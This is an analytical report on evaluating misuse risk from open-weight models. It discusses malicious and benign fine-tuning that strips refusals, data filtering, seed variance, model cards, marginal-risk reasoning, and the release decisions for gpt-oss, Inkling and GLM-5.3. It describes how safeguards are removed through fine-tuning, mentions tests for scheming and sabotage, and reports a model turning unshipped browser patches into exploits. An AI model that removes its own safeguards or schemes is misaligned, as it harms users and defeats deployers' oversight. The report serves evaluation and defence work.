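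METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to how the draft and the published paper differed on these thresholds. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### How strong an adversary to assume

OpenAI assumed that someone misusing its model would be an expert with a large budget, whereas Meta assumed that people misusing Code World Model would not be experts. The right assumption depends on the kind of harm and on whether people share what they make.

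OpenAI's biology threshold concerns the help a model gives novices, but its test assumes a highly skilled attacker. The test still fits the threshold if an expert alters the model and a novice downloads the result. OpenAI's researchers note that a novice probably couldn't have assembled some of the training data they used. If nobody shared altered models, the test would overstate the danger from novices acting alone.

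In cybersecurity, assuming the same attacker may understate the risk. Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic cyber harm to come from advanced groups that already have expertise and want to work on a larger scale. Some of those groups could spend much more than a few million dollars, especially if a government backs them.

The upper limit on OpenAI's hypothetical attacker is also less clear than it looks. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips to train gpt-oss-120b. At $2 per chip-hour, the training run would cost about $4.2 million, which is within a seven-figure budget. That excludes staff, data and failed experiments, which can cost a great deal, but it suggests that the attacker is limited by a lack of expertise at least as much as by a lack of chips.

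METR wasn't asked to consider anyone with more resources than this. It gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the new weights. Even though the start-up means no harm, an attacker could start from its improved model and benefit from training they could never have afforded.

A model's size also affects who is likely to alter it. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, so many people can afford to run and experiment with it. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models need so much computing power and skill that the risk of alteration comes mainly from well-resourced groups. An evaluator might therefore assume fewer but better-resourced attackers for those models.

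### What the EU and NIST ask for

*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (July 10, 2025), a chapter of the European Union's wider code of practice, sets out safety rules for the most advanced general-purpose models. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers who sign agree to match the abilities of likely misusers, and the code lists fine-tuning as one way to do this.

Signatories also agree to test their safeguards against attacks, including fine-tuning, and to test more thoroughly the more their decision depends on those safeguards. They must give evaluation teams suitable access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough time. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The code also calls for enough engineering support to find refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

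The code doesn't specify a misuser's budget, but it does describe the resources of outside criminals who might attack a developer, for example to steal its unpublished weights. It describes them as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. An evaluator could use a similar description for people who fine-tune a model, but the code doesn't instruct them to.

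The American guidance is the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as NIST AI 800-1. The institute, the predecessor of CAISI, was part of the government standards agency NIST. The guidance is voluntary. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the public could comment on this second draft until March 15, 2025. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version.

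The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises evaluators to get the best performance they can through prompts, supporting software and fine-tuning. It says evaluators with fewer resources than an attacker should allow for the gap when interpreting the results. A poorly resourced red team can partly compensate with more access to the model or an easier task. The institute also suggests leaving a margin of safety for what attackers may learn after release, with a larger margin for more severe or uncertain risks.

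For chemical and biological weapons, the guidance describes three kinds of attacker besides governments: an organised violent group with some funding, a person with PhD-level expertise, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. It suggests paying particular attention to how a model might help the less sophisticated attackers. An evaluator could test a different configuration for each kind, such as a downloaded copy with refusals removed for the lone actor and a retrained model for the organised group.

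A small developer can't spend a million dollars attacking its own model, so it would find the American approach easier to follow. But the guidance doesn't explain how to calculate the allowance. If an evaluator spends $10,000 and an attacker could spend $1 million, nobody can yet say reliably how many points to add to the score. Evaluators could narrow the uncertainty by testing the model after several amounts of training and reporting how quickly its score rises.

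### How much retraining filtered knowledge can resist

An attacker can keep retraining a model, and safeguards fail after very different amounts of retraining. Tse and colleagues report that some of the best methods for making a trained model forget dangerous knowledge failed after training on as few as ten unrelated examples, because they had hidden the knowledge without removing it.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining works much better than adding safeguards afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. Their resistance was more than ten times that of existing safeguards added after pretraining, and the filtering didn't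 noticeably harm unrelated abilities. Removing refusals only gets a model to use what it already knows, so an attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject first.

At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, 300 million tokens is about as much text as 2,000 long books. Collecting that much relevant material would be hard for a lone amateur. Training on it would be cheap, however. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter for each token:

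*6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ calculations*

A modern data-centre chip running at 400 trillion calculations a second could finish the training in about nine hours. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker could afford to repeat it thousands of times. The attacker's main obstacle would be finding good training text, and the experiment doesn't show what effect ten times as much text would have.

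An attacker may also be able to skip the retraining, because a model without this knowledge can still use a document it is given. An evaluation of a filtered model should therefore include web search or relevant documents as well as malicious fine-tuning.

Lighter filtering may achieve very little. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous material and also cut several biology-related datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which has similar general ability but was trained without that cut. After they removed refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. Halving the data apparently left enough for the model to learn the subject. The comparison is weaker evidence about removing the most hazardous documents, because OpenAI reused filters from an earlier model and may have applied them to o4-mini too.

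The researchers suggest that an attacker might not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text, because starting with less of it had made so little difference. But they also list restoring the filtered documents among the things that might have raised its scores. They didn't run an experiment to test this, which is the only way to settle it.

### Later tools and the worst case

The results of OpenAI's study can show only the worst that one team achieved with the methods of 2025, although its title refers to "worst-case" risks. OpenAI is more careful in the model card, where it describes the hacking scores as probable lower bounds because better supporting software or elicitation could raise them substantially.

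The software around gpt-oss will improve, even though the model's weights will stay the same. This could matter a lot for hacking, because the model often failed by managing its time badly or abandoning a good approach. Software that tracks progress and divides the work among several copies of the model might prevent some of those failures. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier research in which such software improved performance, but their own attempt to improve it achieved little, so a large gain isn't certain.

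Training methods will also improve, and attackers will be able to train on the outputs of stronger models. OpenAI tried training gpt-oss on successful solutions from a forerunner of o3, but this didn't work. Someone repeating this in late 2026 could use solutions from much better models, or might download a better model instead. Kimi K3, for example, has already completed a simulated network attack without any malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI's reassuring result for gpt-oss is therefore weak evidence of what malicious fine-tuning would do to newer models.

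The estimate can also be too high for most real attackers, who don't have OpenAI's training methods or staff. A model's score on a biology test doesn't account for the materials, equipment and practical work that an attack would need. The estimate would therefore exaggerate the danger of ordinary misuse, but it is still useful for deciding whether to publish the weights, because nobody can take them back afterward.

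Tse and colleagues recommend retesting a model whenever its training methods, tools or ability to act as an agent change significantly. If a model falls just short of the danger threshold when the evaluators have only basic tools, the developer should expect someone to push it over the threshold later.

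## Testing after ordinary fine-tuning

A company that trains a model to answer customers' questions or summarise documents can weaken the model's refusals without meaning to, even if the data contains nothing harmful and the model gets better at its new job.

Whether refusals survive ordinary fine-tuning matters much more to deployers who rely on them, and to the people they serve, than to attackers, who can download a copy with the refusals already removed. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot for high-school students whose makers trust the original model's safety training and don't check whether it survived the fine-tuning. The chatbot may then give students harmful replies unrelated to their lessons.

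### The 2023 finding

Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of everyday instructions with answers. They also fine-tuned the Llama model on LLaVA-Instruct, a collection of questions about images. They sent each model 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies with the worst rating, before and after one pass through the training data.

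| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Harmless data weakened safety much less than harmful data did. Training the Llama model on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful responses to 80%. Adding 500 examples of refusals to the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the original 5.5%.

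### What holds for newer models

Both of those models are old, but the effect persists in newer ones. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned copies of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In 84 of them, the compliance rate on harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points.

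The type of data made a big difference. Three of the five datasets consisted of general or coding instructions with answers. Training on the other two, which contained school mathematics problems and medical exam questions, mostly left refusals intact. The table gives compliance rates for four of the models. The ranges cover copies trained with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged.

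| Model | Before fine-tuning | After instruction data | After maths or medical exam data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–28.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% |

Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B complied with fewer harmful requests than Qwen3-8B. After fine-tuning on instruction data, every copy of Llama complied with more of them than any copy of Qwen. A company that compared only the published weights could therefore choose the model whose refusals are more easily weakened by fine-tuning.

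The type of data alone doesn't reliably predict how fine-tuning will affect a model's safety. The mathematics problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on up to five subjects each, and average refusal rates fell in 15 of the 16 combinations. The changes differed widely between models trained on the same subject. Training on code, for example, lowered the rate by 0.3 points in a Qwen model and by 64.5 points in a Llama model.

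The 2023 study suggested two possible causes. The model might forget its safety training, or learning to be more helpful might conflict with refusing. Cao and colleagues tested a version of the first idea by building a simple classifier that used each original model's activations to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applying it unchanged to the fine-tuned copies.

At the end of the request, the classifier worked as well in all 138 copies as in the originals. Just before the reply began, harmful requests had moved closer to harmless ones, with the largest shifts in the copies whose refusals had weakened most. So the copies still distinguished harmful from harmless requests, but the distinction had less influence on whether they refused. This fits an explanation that *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) includes in its research survey, that safety training mainly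 affects the first few words of a reply. Cao and colleagues don't claim to have shown what causes the weaker refusals. The classifier was also less accurate on requests from other sources.

A fine-tuned copy might correctly label a request as harmful when asked and still answer it, so evaluators need to test how it responds when given the request.

### One fine-tuned copy is a sample

Chance affects ordinary fine-tuning just as it affects attacks on safeguards, so two copies that differ only in their random seed can behave differently.

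In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada measured how much such trivial changes matter. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Alpaca and Dolly. They used five seeds for each combination of model and dataset and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data, for a total of 100 copies. They made another 50 by training the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions. They tested the copies with 440 unsafe requests.

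In the most extreme case, Llama copies that differed only in their seed complied with between 73% and 82% of the requests, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. Some of this difference may come from chance in the replies, because a single copy's score also changed when the team repeated the test. One copy responded to a racist request with a reprimand on one attempt and fulfilled it on another.

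Training the Llama model on its own answers did far less damage than training it on the answers supplied with the two datasets. This suggests that the damage comes mostly from the new content or style of the answers rather than from the mechanics of fine-tuning.

The paper describes both original models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the base versions, which may have had little refusal training to lose. If the team used the base versions, some of the increase in compliance over the original models may reflect a base model learning to answer requests, though the differences between seeds would still be real.

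Cao and colleagues started from chat models and also found large differences. Copies that differed only in their seed had compliance rates a median of 5 and as much as 26 points apart. In 4 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, fine-tuning raised compliance by at least ten points with some seeds but not others, so two evaluators who each trained one copy could have disagreed about whether the training weakened the model's refusals.

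An evaluator who reports how a model behaves "after fine-tuning" should therefore train several copies and give the range. Even then, the range may be too narrow. If five copies differ only by chance, a sixth is equally likely to rank anywhere among the six, so it has a one in six chance of being worse than all of the first five. Reducing that chance to one in twenty takes 19 copies.

The choice of test can also reverse the result. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on school mathematics. Its harmfulness rate was much lower than the original model's on one set of harmful requests but higher on another. Averaging the two results would hide this difference, so evaluators should report them separately.

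### A survey of fine-tuned models on Hugging Face

Evaluators could test some of the thousands of fine-tuned models that people have already published instead of making their own. Han and Takahashi (2026) did this in *Safety Direction Adapter* with models of 1 to 2 billion parameters.

Han and Takahashi took the four models in this size range with the most fine-tuned versions and found 2,688 derivatives on Hugging Face. A keyword search of the documentation left 1,298. An AI model then checked whether each description covered the task, the training method, the data and safety. They chose a varied set by hand from the derivatives with the fullest documentation, and kept only two of the four families. They then compared eight versions of Llama-3.2-1B and four of Qwen3-1.7B with the developers' own chat models.

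On tests of resistance to harmful requests, the Llama versions scored an average of 4.9 points lower than Meta's chat model, and the Qwen versions averaged 0.7 points higher than Alibaba's. But individual Qwen versions ranged from 13.5 points worse to 18.5 points better. The version that improved most also scored about 30 points worse at accepting harmless requests, so much of its apparent safety may have come from refusing too often.

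Han and Takahashi's sample doesn't represent the fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, and they don't claim it does. They favoured well-documented models and deliberately included a refusal-removed copy and a model trained on harmful data. They also counted Meta's base model among the eight Llama versions, although Meta made the chat version from it. Without the base model and the refusal-removed copy, the average Llama loss falls from 4.9 to 3.3 points. Most of the remaining loss comes from one model, which lost 14.2 points even though its makers had trained it on a content-safety dataset.

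The test may also have missed some of the loss of safety. Every model ran with a system prompt telling it to refuse unsafe requests, and a deployer might not use such a prompt. The refusal-removed copy scored only 1.9 points below the original, a surprisingly small drop for a model altered specifically to stop it refusing. The survey is good evidence that published fine-tunes vary a lot, but not of how much safety a typical one has lost.

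### What model cards tell people who fine-tune

A deployer who wants to know whether a model's refusals will survive fine-tuning would probably look at the model card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a card, and 75% of the models had some safety content. That figure may be too high, because safety content was identified by keyword search and some keywords were as general as "capabilities". Only 21% had an acceptable-use policy.

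Chae and colleagues argue that the cards give too little information about where a model's safety behaviour came from and when it fails. They propose a standard "safety card" that would disclose:

- the models it descends from, including any whose outputs the developer used as training data
- how the developer trained it to refuse, and whether people or another AI model judged the replies
- how it responds to harmful requests that are direct, reworded, disguised as role-play or spread over a conversation
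- how little extra training can weaken its safeguards, if the developer knows
- a warning that the results apply only to this release, and that anyone who fine-tunes the model should test it again and update the card.

They consider the objection that mandatory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often burden companies without informing anyone. They reply that people who build on open-weight models have more technical knowledge than ordinary consumers. They also concede that developers may report selectively and suggest outside audits as a partial remedy.

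The warning would correct a common mistake, but it wouldn't help anyone choose a model, because almost any developer could truthfully say that fine-tuning may weaken its model's safeguards. A deployer would need numerical test results to compare two models, and the proposed card makes these optional. A line reporting that compliance rose from 0.7% to between 34% and 59% after a specified kind of training would be much more useful than a ticked box.

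### A clinic that trains on its own notes

Seth and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors, much as a clinic might fine-tune an open-weight model on its own notes to draft replies to patients. The model's score on medical exam questions held steady, but its refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. A clinic that tested only the model's medical knowledge would miss a drop like this.

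But fine-tuning on medical exam questions barely affected refusals in Cao and colleagues' study. The format may explain the difference, since a consultation is an open-ended reply to someone asking for help and an exam answer is not, but the two studies also used different models and settings. The clinic's notes are neither consultations nor exam questions, so neither result reliably predicts how fine-tuning on the notes would affect refusals.

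Before release, the developer could have fine-tuned the model on public medical data of both kinds, using several seeds and common training methods. Publishing the range of results would have shown the clinic how fragile the model's refusals were. The developer could also have recommended training settings and supplied examples of refusals to mix into the data.

The developer couldn't have tested the effect of the clinic's notes, because the notes are confidential. Only the clinic can test its copy. It can do this by sending the same harmful requests to the original model and the copy under the same system prompt. It also needs to check whether the copy reveals details from one patient's notes to another patient.

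General refusal tests don't cover the mistakes most likely to hurt a patient, such as a wrong dose or false reassurance. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) compares three medical models with three general ones. Their average risk severity was almost the same, between 1.24 and 1.43 on a scale from 0 to 5, but the kinds of risk differed. Some of the medical models gave safer dosing advice but were more overconfident. A clinic that looked only at the overall score would see no reason to change its checks.

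Seth and colleagues found a more serious example in finance. They trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell by only four percentage points. On requests designed to draw out unfair lending decisions, it never refused, and it cited characteristics such as sex or religion in 96% of its replies, up from 67% before fine-tuning. Someone who knew lending law had to write those requests, just as someone with medical experience would have to write the clinic's.

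The clinic would still have to test a ready-made medical model if it downloaded one. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares medical models with the general models they were built from. It reports that UltraMedical was consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe.

Unlike the developer, the clinic doesn't need a range, because its patients will use one particular copy. But it needs to repeat the tests whenever it retrains the model, since each training run produces a new copy. If it trains five copies and picks the one with the best safety score, it should test that copy again on new questions, because the best of five scores is probably partly luck.

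### Which changes are plausible

A developer can't test every change someone might make, so it has to decide which ones are plausible. A change can reasonably be considered plausible if a deployer would make it for a legitimate purpose, with data and methods the deployer is likely to have, and if the resulting model is good enough to use.

A change isn't plausible in this sense just because the training data is harmless. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) describes training on harmless audio that researchers had selected for its effect on safety. The success rate of attacks rose from single digits to as much as 87%. Few deployers would select data that way, so this result is closer to a worst case than to ordinary use. But some could end up with similar data by accident, such as a poison helpline whose records are full of questions about dangerous chemicals.

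The fine-tuned model being tested should also be good enough to use, and some experimental fine-tunes are not. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) reports that one fine-tune made a model worse at the task it was meant to learn. Nobody would have a reason to deploy that model, and its weaker safety might just reflect general damage. But another model, trained to summarise news, got better at summarising, and its measured rate of unsafe replies in Korean still rose by 4.5 points.

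Once evaluators have a definition, they need a manageable set of examples. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) selects examples by how often model families, training methods and datasets appear on Hugging Face. Other evaluators can repeat this procedure, and it prevents a developer from choosing only the datasets that make its model look good. But it gives a student's abandoned experiment the same weight as a product with a million users, and it omits private models like the clinic's.

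Nobody knows how common each kind of fine-tuning is among private deployers, so a single average across all kinds would depend on guesswork. Evaluators would do better to cover the differences known to matter, such as whether the training data is instructions or exam questions and whether the training uses LoRA or updates all the weights, and report each group separately. This can be done with little data. Cao and colleagues used only 1,600 training examples for each LoRA copy. An evaluator could also keep one or two datasets private, as CAISI does with the questions in its safeguard tests.

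If evaluators choose which fine-tuning changes to test by how common they are, they will almost never include rare but legitimate changes with severe consequences, such as the retraining by a biology start-up that METR described. An evaluator concerned about biological weapons should add a case like that.

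## Comparing models and judging the risk a release adds

Even a thorough test of an altered copy doesn't settle whether a developer should publish the weights, because people may already be able to download an equally dangerous model.

### Marginal and absolute risk

*Marginal risk* is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. *Absolute risk* is the total risk after the release, including the part that existed before. Suppose 5% of attempts at some crime succeed with today's tools and 6% would succeed with a new model. The absolute risk is 6%, and the marginal risk is one percentage point.

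The idea entered the debate about open-weight models mainly through Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They ask anyone who claims that open models make some kind of misuse worse to work through six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate how much of the risk exists without open models.
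3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of what open models add.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six could still be correct, but they couldn't show an added risk by themselves. The team also judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. It considered the risk considerable for fake sexual images. People had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular individuals, and once someone shared such a model, non-experts could use it.

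How much risk a release adds depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It reports that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they refer to. The choice matters because a model could add a lot of risk compared with 2023 technology but almost none compared with models people can already download.

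### How Thinking Machines judged Inkling

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a release decision that relied on a post-AI baseline. The company was deciding whether to publish Inkling, and later the smaller Inkling-Small, in July 2026. Neither was among the most capable models, so the company mainly asked whether publishing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

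The company's own tests measured what the models knew about weapons and hacking and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The company also sent the models a wide range of harmful requests, including tasks that involved using tools, and paired harmful prompts with harmless lookalikes in text, images and audio, across 17 languages. In all three areas, the results were in line with those of other open-weight models.

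Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse. Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users, on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested. None of them found capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow. Those that tested safeguards found none meaningfully weaker than the safeguards of existing open-weight models.

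Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned copies of both models to comply with harmful requests, because "refusal behavior cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" once the weights are public. The copies gave no new help with weapons or hacking and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk.

Different steps of this argument depend on different configurations.

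| Step in the argument | Configuration that can support it |
|---|---|
| Inkling's safeguards are about as strong as those of other open models | Inkling and its rivals with refusals intact |
| Inkling adds no dangerous capability once someone removes its refusals | Refusal-removed copies of Inkling and its rivals |
| Retraining Inkling for a harmful task wouldn't make it more dangerous than its rivals | Inkling and its rivals after malicious fine-tuning that adds skill |

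The first step matters to people who use Inkling as published, but it adds little to the argument about deliberate misuse, as the company's remark about refusals implies. On the dangerous prompts in FORTRESS, Thinking Machines Lab reports a safety score of 36.0% for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, less than half of Inkling's. That difference is large for a company choosing a chatbot, but it matters much less to someone who plans to remove the refusals from either model.

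The conclusion depends mostly on the second step. Thinking Machines doesn't say whether it also removed the rivals' refusals. If it didn't, refusals may have lowered the rivals' scores and made Inkling look more dangerous by comparison, in which case the conclusion would be better supported than it appears. Poor elicitation of Inkling would be more worrying because it would make Inkling look less dangerous, and the company published no scores that would let outsiders judge whether this happened.

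The company describes its fine-tuning as a way to elicit worst-case capabilities, but it trained the copies to comply and doesn't mention training them to be better at hacking or biology. The study therefore gives little support to the third step. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss did more to train for such skills.

The conclusion is still plausible because stronger models were already public. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released a month earlier, scored 82.7% on a test of command-line tasks, against 63.8% for Inkling. This is only indirect evidence. Thinking Machines suspects that some dangerous capabilities, particularly in biology, depend on specific training documents and not just on general intelligence.

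A model with no new abilities can still add risk by being easier to run, which test scores alone don't measure. Thinking Machines considered this risk too. The compressed version of Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of memory across several data-centre chips, whereas Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) lists 180 gigabytes for the compressed small model, which fits on one of the newest chips.

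### Matching configurations

A difference between two models' scores means little if the evaluator tested them in different configurations. Common mismatches push the result in different directions:

| Mismatch | Effect |
|---|---|
| Evaluators fine-tune the new model for misuse, but not its open rivals | The new model looks more dangerous relative to its rivals than it is |
| Evaluators turn off a closed model's filters but leave an open model's refusals on | The open model looks further behind than it is, if it refuses or holds back |
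| Evaluators leave a closed model's filters on when measuring capability | The open model looks closer than it is |
| Evaluators tune the prompts or tools for one model only | That model looks more capable relative to the others than it is |

The first mismatch made gpt-oss look riskier in OpenAI's comparison with other open models. In Meta's comparison, gpt-oss's "soft refusals" may have made Code World Model look riskier too. Both errors were on the cautious side.

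The second mismatch can be more dangerous, because it makes an open model look weaker. CAISI's capability tests have this mismatch. It probably had little effect on the hacking results, since GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 attempted the exploit tasks anyway. It could matter much more in biology, where models refuse more often.

Even a time limit can favour one model. Z.ai's model card for its newer model, *GLM-5.3*, includes results on ExploitGym, a set of 869 hacking tasks. With two hours per task, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks, almost three times as many as Kimi K3, which completed 36. But Z.ai calculated the time by assuming that GLM-5.3 produces 115 tokens a second and Kimi K3 only 40. At those speeds, Kimi K3 needs about six hours to write as much as GLM-5.3 does in two. Given six hours per task, Kimi K3 completed 70, so GLM-5.3 completed 1.5 times as many with roughly the same amount of text. The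 two-hour comparison is relevant to an attacker racing to use a flaw before someone fixes it, but the comparison at similar amounts of text matters more if the attacker has plenty of time.

The same card lists one of Anthropic's models as "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)" without explaining the label. If "fallback" means that a less capable model took over when safeguards stopped Fable, the scores understate what Fable can do, and GLM-5.3 is further behind than the scores indicate.

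Identical settings suit a comparison of capability, but marginal risk depends on what a particular attacker can get. For an open-weight rival, that includes a copy with the refusals removed. For a closed rival, it is usually the public service with its filters on, plus whatever the attacker can get past them. Publishing an open model could therefore add a lot of risk even if it only equals a closed model tested without filters, because attackers usually can't use the closed model that way.

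### Five small steps

Suppose 1,000 groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack, and 20 succeed without help from AI. Five developers then publish models one after another, each model slightly more useful to attackers than the last. The developers all follow the same rule, which allows a release if it would add no more than 30 successful attacks a year to the number expected with the best existing model.

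| Release | Successful attacks a year | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | – | – |
| First | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Second | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Third | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Fourth | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Fifth | 120 | 20 | 100 |

Every release passes, but the number of successful attacks rises sixfold. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem. A fixed limit of 50 attacks above the starting level would have stopped the third release.

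The result also depends on the order of release. The fifth developer's model passes the test only because four others came before it. If it had been released first, it would have added 100 attacks a year and easily failed.

Developers might not notice the small increases from one model to the next. They can't measure attacks that haven't happened, so they rely on test scores, which are often uncertain by several percentage points. If each model scores two points higher than the last and the uncertainty is six points, every developer can honestly report that it found no clear difference from existing models.

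Marginal risk still correctly describes an individual developer's choice. Once the fourth model is public, withholding the fifth prevents 20 attacks a year, not 120. But a government rule covering all five developers could prevent 100. The essay *marginal risk is bs* calls marginal reasoning "anti-cooperative" for this reason, arguing that developers ought to coordinate to avoid building any AI that poses unacceptable risks. It also argues that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for putting everyone's lives at risk.

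The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says a fixed standard is clear and consistent but could hold back developers who follow it while others proceed with weaker safeguards. The Forum acknowledges that judging each model against the current level of risk may allow "risk creep", and treats the choice of baseline as unresolved.

Some harms also grow even when a new model is no worse than the last. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* gives the example of bad health advice, which is likely to increase with the number of users. A second chatbot that gives equally bad advice to a million new people adds harm, even if it has the same test scores as the first. The argument that people could already get the same thing elsewhere is much stronger for a determined attacker, who would have looked for it, than for a patient who wouldn't have.

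### Whether defences keep up

Defenders will adapt, but the table assumes they won't. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* suggests that stronger defences and a more resilient society could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. In the example, defenders would have to stop 100 of the 120 attacks, or about 83%, to get back to the original 20. Stopping half would still leave 60, three times the original number.

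Open models can help defenders. According to Axios, Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them high or critical in severity. Even a very capable closed model is of little use to defenders if it refuses to do security work. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its own systems after the safeguards on American models kept them from helping.

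But finding and fixing a flaw doesn't protect users until they have the fix, and publishing the fix shows attackers where the flaw is. Lee, in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, describes how GLM-5.3 took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users, and turned them into working attacks. It did this for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks required only one click from the victim. Software makers could respond by shipping fixes faster or publishing them later.

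Kapoor and colleagues made their favourable judgement about software flaws in early 2024, when they knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for flaws with open models. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. Models are much better now, so the 2024 judgement can't support a release today without new evidence on both points.

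### How far open models trail

How much time defenders have depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In July 2026, AISI estimated this lag at four to seven months by finding the closed model that performed about as well as each leading open one and comparing their release dates. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. On simulated company networks, it matched Opus 4.5, which had come out almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than hacking tasks. For open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

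The true gap may be slightly smaller, since AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models. The open models were also cheaper at their developers' advertised prices. A full-length network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Opus model, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make nearly twice as many attempts with GLM-5.2. Comparing models at equal numbers of attempts leaves out this advantage.

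In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used an index from the research organisation Epoch AI to estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. The methods and models differ, so this doesn't show that the gap widened after July.

The lag in months between open and closed models also does not measure how dangerous the open models are. If open models stay six months behind closed models that are improving rapidly, the capability that anyone can download keeps rising.

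### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Thinking Machines could argue that stronger models than Inkling were already available. The developer of the strongest open model can't use that argument.

Z.ai faced this problem on August 14, 2026, when it announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Z.ai had trained the model to find security flaws, but according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, its ability to exploit them improved more than Z.ai had intended. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 32.2% for Kimi K3. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, it scored 84.5%, slightly above the best closed models in Z.ai's comparison.

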